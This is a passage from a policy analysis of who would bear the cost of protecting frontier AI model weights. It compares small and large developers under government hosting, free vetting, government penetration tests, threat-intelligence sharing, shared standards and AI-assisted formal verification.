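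Another option would extend FedRAMP to AI developers that want to sell to federal agencies, with three tiers of requirements. A small developer could avoid the cost by giving up federal customers, but its model might then be poorly protected. The other two options, an industry-run certification scheme and voluntary cooperation with the government, would be cheaper for small firms, but the RAND team expects them to provide less security. These ratings are the team's judgements, informed by its case studies and 17 interviews, and don't include cost figures for firms of different sizes.

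### How far does the comparison apply to AI developers?

AI developers have much more money per employee than most contractors. Level 3 would cost the firm of 200 about $3,800 per employee per year, which is less than 1% of the $500,000 that the worked example assumes for pay and overheads. For a workshop with 20 employees at $100,000 each, the SBA's upper estimate would add nearly 10% to labour costs. The SBA says such pressures led many firms to leave defence work or consider leaving, but an AI developer wouldn't necessarily give up because of similar rules.

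Protecting a frontier model costs far more than protecting controlled unclassified information (CUI). In the worked example, the small firm still pays $300,000 per employee after hosting, nearly 80 times the CMMC Level 3 figure. CMMC does not require cleared custodians around the clock or shielded rooms for everyone who writes code. Some of these measures have a minimum size, so the fixed cost, f, could be a larger share of the total at SL5 than at Level 3.

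The Department of Defense also assumes that small contractors have simpler networks than large ones, which is one reason it estimates much lower Level 3 costs for them. A small AI developer may have an unusually complicated network for its size, with thousands of experiments running and AI agents writing code. The government would take over part of that network if it hosted training, but a developer that kept its own research computers might have costs closer to those of a larger contractor.

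The Pentagon could pause outside assessments because a supplier with weak security usually exposes only part of a weapons programme. A small tenant may hold the complete weights of a frontier model, so a host that gave it the same relief would take a much greater risk.

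## Could the government or shared services take over the remaining costs too?

So far the host has supplied little more than a guarded site. But a government also employs background investigators, hackers and intelligence analysts, and it could assign them to help the developers it hosts. The government would then bear some of the costs that seemed to stay with the developer.

Nevo's facility is part of a larger programme, much of which would help developers wherever they train. Mitch and colleagues suggest several of the same services in a chapter on voluntary cooperation between government and industry. The table sorts the main services by their effect on a tenant. Only help with fixed costs narrows the gap in cost per employee between small and large firms.

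| Service | Effect on the tenant's costs | Narrows the gap? | What the tenant still does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Background investigations | Replaces most screening costs | Hardly | Monitors staff and decides on access |
| Test attacks by state hackers | Replaces outside testers | Yes | Fixes the flaws |
| Threat intelligence | Adds liaison work, but may prevent losses | No, widens it slightly | Reads the warnings and acts on them |
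| Software auditing and hardening | Lowers the cost of checking software | Yes | Secures its own code |
| Desks at the training site | Replaces secure rooms and escorts | Yes | Protects its ordinary office systems |

Desks for researchers would require a change to Nevo's plan, since he would admit only people needed to run the facility.

### Free background checks

Mitch and colleagues describe three ways for the government to vet a developer's staff:

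- It could extend security clearances to people in sensitive jobs, even if they do no government work. A small tenant would no longer need a sponsor, but non-citizens couldn't take part.
- It could run a tailored check, for example for ties to foreign intelligence services, and give the findings to the developer. The developer would then decide whether to hire the person or restrict their access. This could cover foreign nationals, but DCSA would need new legal powers.
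- It could compare names that developers send in with security databases, and answer with a simple pass or fail.

Chemical plants once had to screen staff against a terrorist watch list, and the screening identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism. Mitch and colleagues warn that such checks can flag innocent people because of outdated records, and can miss insiders who are careless or want money.

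Free vetting would save both firms about the same amount per employee, because an investigation costs the same whatever the firm's size. A small tenant would gain more from priority in the queue, since delays hurt it more.

### Attack tests by government hackers

Nevo wants the National Security Agency (NSA), US Cyber Command and the CIA to test the security of strategically important AI systems every quarter by attacking them. They would exploit software flaws that have no fix yet, break into buildings and deceive employees. They would also log in with an insider's credentials to see how much harm a disloyal employee could do. Nevo argues that commercial testers can't replicate the techniques of state hackers.

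Government testers can also spend longer on one target. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, once tested another agency's defences for eight months, while Mitch and colleagues found that private tests typically take two or three months. At $500,000 per person per year, a three-month test by five people costs about $625,000. That is $3,125 per employee in the firm of 200 and $125 in the firm of 5,000, so free government tests would mainly help small AI developers. Government teams already test some defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure for free.

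The government may not have enough testers. Testing ten developers four times a year means 40 tests. If each test took five people two months, the government would need about 33 full-time testers. If each took the same team eight months, it would need about 133. Mitch and colleagues report that government teams struggle to keep staff and to meet demand from the Pentagon, and that CISA lost testers in early 2025. If the agencies could not test every developer, they would probably start with the most capable models, most of which belong to large developers.

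The tenant also has to fix the flaws the testers find, and Nevo would require it to fix critical ones quickly. A small firm might have to take its only network engineer off a training run to do this. Some developers may not want government hackers in their systems, because the testers could see trade secrets or find weaknesses that lead to more regulation. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with joint exercises, in which the developer's security staff watch the attack and learn to detect it.

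### Threat intelligence creates work

Mitch and colleagues give an example of how intelligence sharing could work. An intelligence agency learns that someone is sending deceptive emails to AI developers, and writes a warning that leaves out its secret sources. A lead agency passes the warning to the developers. Each developer searches its systems for signs of the attack and reports back, even if it finds nothing. The lead agency then combines the reports, removes the companies' names and sends the results to the intelligence agencies.

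The search and the report take up the developer's time. More detailed warnings may be classified. The developer then needs someone with a clearance and access to a secure room, and that person can't share the details with most colleagues. One industry expert told the RAND team that the government shares too much technical data that companies can get elsewhere, and too little analysis to help executives decide how much to spend on security. Mitch and colleagues add that too much information can hide the warnings that would have stopped an attack.

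A young AI company may have nobody to read any of this. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024), Jeffrey Ladish recalled that at one point in 2022 he and Ben Mann were Anthropic's only security staff, and both worked on security part-time. If liaison with the agencies took one full-time employee, it would cost $500,000 a year, or $2,500 per employee in the firm of 200 and $100 in the firm of 5,000. For the small firm, that cost would equal four-fifths of its savings on test attacks.

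Developers would have less work if one body dealt with the security agencies for them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, could do this for its members. Small developers outside the forum wouldn't benefit unless it let them join or passed information on to them. A government that hosts training could do more for the developers it hosts, because it could search the training site for signs of an attack without asking them. To search their office networks as well, it would need access to the systems where they keep their messages and personnel records.

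### When would the host be running the firm?

Suppose a training run starts to fail, and the engineer repairing it needs to know how a colleague prepared the data. Her manager has to weigh the risk of telling her against the harm of leaving the run broken. A government official could make this decision only by learning what each researcher is working on and whose help would be useful. The official would then also be deciding who works on the next model, which is a large part of managing an AI developer.

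These decisions take little paid time. If each of the small firm's 100 researchers on the secure network needs new access once a month, and each request takes a manager 20 minutes, the total is 400 hours a year, or about $110,000. The large firm's 500 researchers would need 2,000 hours, at the same cost per researcher. So the main cost that the state can't take over without managing the firm gives large firms little advantage, at least by this measure. A bad decision could still cost far more than the time spent on it.

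The host can refuse to let someone into its building, set rules for compartments in advance, and later check the records to see whether the tenant followed them, all without crossing this line. Mitch and colleagues' strictest regulatory option also includes the power to stop a training run after a serious security failure, but even that is different from choosing what to train.

If every researcher needs a clearance, the government can veto much of the firm's hiring, although it doesn't choose the candidates. The tailored check leaves that decision with the developer, so it better suits a firm that wants to stay independent. However, the developer also keeps the cost of judging ambiguous findings, and a small firm may have nobody who has done this before.

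*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) examines a scenario that goes beyond hosting, in which the US government takes direct control of AGI development. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people in all intellectual abilities. The government would then pay for security and make the daily decisions, but no independent small developers would remain to benefit.

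### Can one government protect several developers?

A host with several tenants would have to guard several valuable models at once. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, argues that the US government could either provide strong security for several projects or require them to have it. If the government provides the security, it takes over a fixed cost. If it only requires security, each firm has to pay, and large firms keep their advantage over small ones.

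In the discussion that followed, critics objected that the weakest project would set the overall level of security, and that more projects would mean more people who could leak. Hadshar replied that she expected the government could provide SL4, and maybe SL5, to two to five projects.

Whether the weakest project matters most depends on how the attacker behaves. The table assumes that all the models are equally valuable and that someone attacks every project each year. The percentages are only illustrative.

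| Arrangement | Chance of losing at least one model in a year | Average number of models lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One project with a 5% risk | 5% | 0.05 |
| Five separate projects, each with a 5% risk | 23% | 0.25 |
| The same, but one has a 20% risk | 35% | 0.4 |
| Five projects behind one shared defence with a 5% risk of failing | 5% | 0.25 |

When someone attacks all five projects, each one adds to the risk, so improving any of them helps. But if the attacker can make only one serious attempt and knows which project is weakest, that attempt has a 20% chance of succeeding, however well the other four defend themselves. The critics are right about that attacker, as long as the weakest project has a model worth stealing.

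A shared site has the lowest chance of losing at least one model, because there is only one defence to break. However, the last row assumes that a single failure exposes all five models. If losing one frontier model is nearly as bad for the country as losing five, sharing a site is clearly safer than guarding five sites equally well. A developer cares mostly about its own model, which faces a 5% risk in both cases. Sharing could even raise that risk. Forethought's note warns that a single large project might attract earlier and more serious attacks, and a shared site might too. The tenants' offices would also remain separate, so the objection about the weakest project still applies there.

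Hadshar also argued that each project only needs to be secure enough for the danger its model poses, even if a single project would be more secure. This seems like the right standard for policy, but it leaves open whether five projects could meet it.

The objection about leaks is based on the number of projects, but merging projects reduces the risk only if fewer people end up with access. Hadshar's example compares three developers of 100 people each with a merged national project that has grown to 1,000. At Dean's assumed rate of one leaker in 200, the three developers have a 78% chance of at least one leaker between them, and the merged project has a 99% chance.

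The critics have a better case when several firms know the same secret. If 20 people at each of five firms know a training method, 100 people could leak it, and there is a 39% chance that at least one of them is a leaker. If only 20 people in a merged project knew it, the chance would be 10%. State hosting can't remove this duplication while the tenants remain competitors.

Hadshar's range of two to five projects was a personal expectation, and she gave no costing to support it. If it is about right, the largest firms could fill all the places, leaving none for small developers, particularly if the government admits the most dangerous models first. To help small firms, the government would have to reserve places for them or build more capacity than the leading developers need.

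### Standards and commercial services

Developers could also share some costs without a state facility. Mitch and colleagues compared the 126 measures that RAND recommends at SL2 to SL4 with five existing sets of security guidance, and found no detailed standard for several of the measures, including monitoring every use of the weights, vetting investors and testing defences by trying to steal the weights. A developer that wants these protections has to design them itself. If this takes five people a year, it costs $2.5 million, or $12,500 per employee in the firm of 200 and $500 in the firm of 5,000. A good common standard could save most of that, though each firm would still have to implement the measures.

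According to SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI developers, chip suppliers and data centre operators, are working on a technical roadmap. Their involvement should make the roadmap more practical. But firms that can spare staff for this work will have more influence, so the standard may suit large developers' systems better than small ones'. NIST, the federal standards agency, could consult more widely, but its usual process may be too slow for AI. It has begun publishing early drafts to save time, but Mitch and colleagues warn that this could lock in a method before anyone knows which one works best.

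CSET suggests that government research could produce free, well-documented designs for letting people use a model without exposing its weights. These would help small developers more than another list of requirements, because developers could use them instead of paying engineers to create their own.

Commercial services can spread the cost of staff as well as design. A round-the-clock security team of ten would cost a developer about $5 million a year. A security company that used one such team to watch ten developers' networks could charge each about $500,000 a year plus its profit. The isolated network in the SL5 standard can't send its records over the internet, so some of the company's analysts would have to work in the tenant's secure rooms. The company would also be one more supplier that could expose all its customers at once.

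### AI-written proofs of software security

Checking outside software is another large fixed cost, and AI may reduce it. Ordinary testing tries a program on some inputs, while formal verification produces a computer-checked mathematical proof that the program has a stated property for every input the proof covers. Such proofs used to take years of expert work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

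In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs cover the compiled code, which is what computers run, so users don't have to trust the program that translated it from the source code. Claude also found bugs that people had missed for years, and in some cases fixed them before completing the proof.

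When developers publish such proofs, every firm that uses the library can benefit. Suppose the proofs let each firm halve the ten-person team that checks outside software. The small firm saves $12,500 per employee and the large one $500, so the gap between their costs per employee narrows by $12,000.

Proofs about a firm's own code are harder to share, because somebody has to state what that code should do. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that AI can automate the most difficult and time-consuming parts of verification and make it easier for non-experts. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, agree that proofs are getting easier to produce, but argue that the hard part is now choosing what to prove and which assumptions to make. Both works come from companies that do verification and have an interest in showing that it is useful.

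Tolmach and Klaus seem closer to right for a tenant with unusual software. A gateway that is proven never to crash could still send weights to the wrong person. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that such logic bugs, in which a program breaks the unwritten rules for how it should behave, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. A proof against crashes also wouldn't have stopped the poisoned versions of LiteLLM, which stole passwords as the hackers intended.

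Writing good specifications also has a fixed cost. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes a method in which people define once how to generate the specifications for a type of task, and AI then completes any number of such tasks without more human oversight. The company reports that this was 350 times as fast as manual verification when it translated proofs from one formal language to another. A firm with a lot of similar code gains the most, because it spreads the initial work over more tasks. If a tenant needed two specialists for this, hiring them would cost $5,000 per employee in the firm of 200 and $200 per employee in the firm of 5,000. The small firm would still save money overall if it also saved $12,500 per employee on checking outside packages, but it might struggle to recruit the specialists.

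Nevo would have the defence research agency DARPA develop verification tools for organisations without this expertise, and tools that rewrite insecure software automatically. Even with these, nobody is likely to verify all of a leading AI company's code soon. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends, as a lower-risk investment, verifying widely used programs of under 200,000 lines, with concrete plans for getting people to adopt them. Nevo notes that the code at leading AI companies can run to billions of lines, and one billion is 5,000 times that limit.

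A state facility would be a good place to start, because its gateway and the system that checks code signatures could be fairly small programs that every tenant depends on. The host could pay experts to specify and verify them once, and a tenant with 200 employees would get the same protection as one with 5,000 without hiring a specialist.
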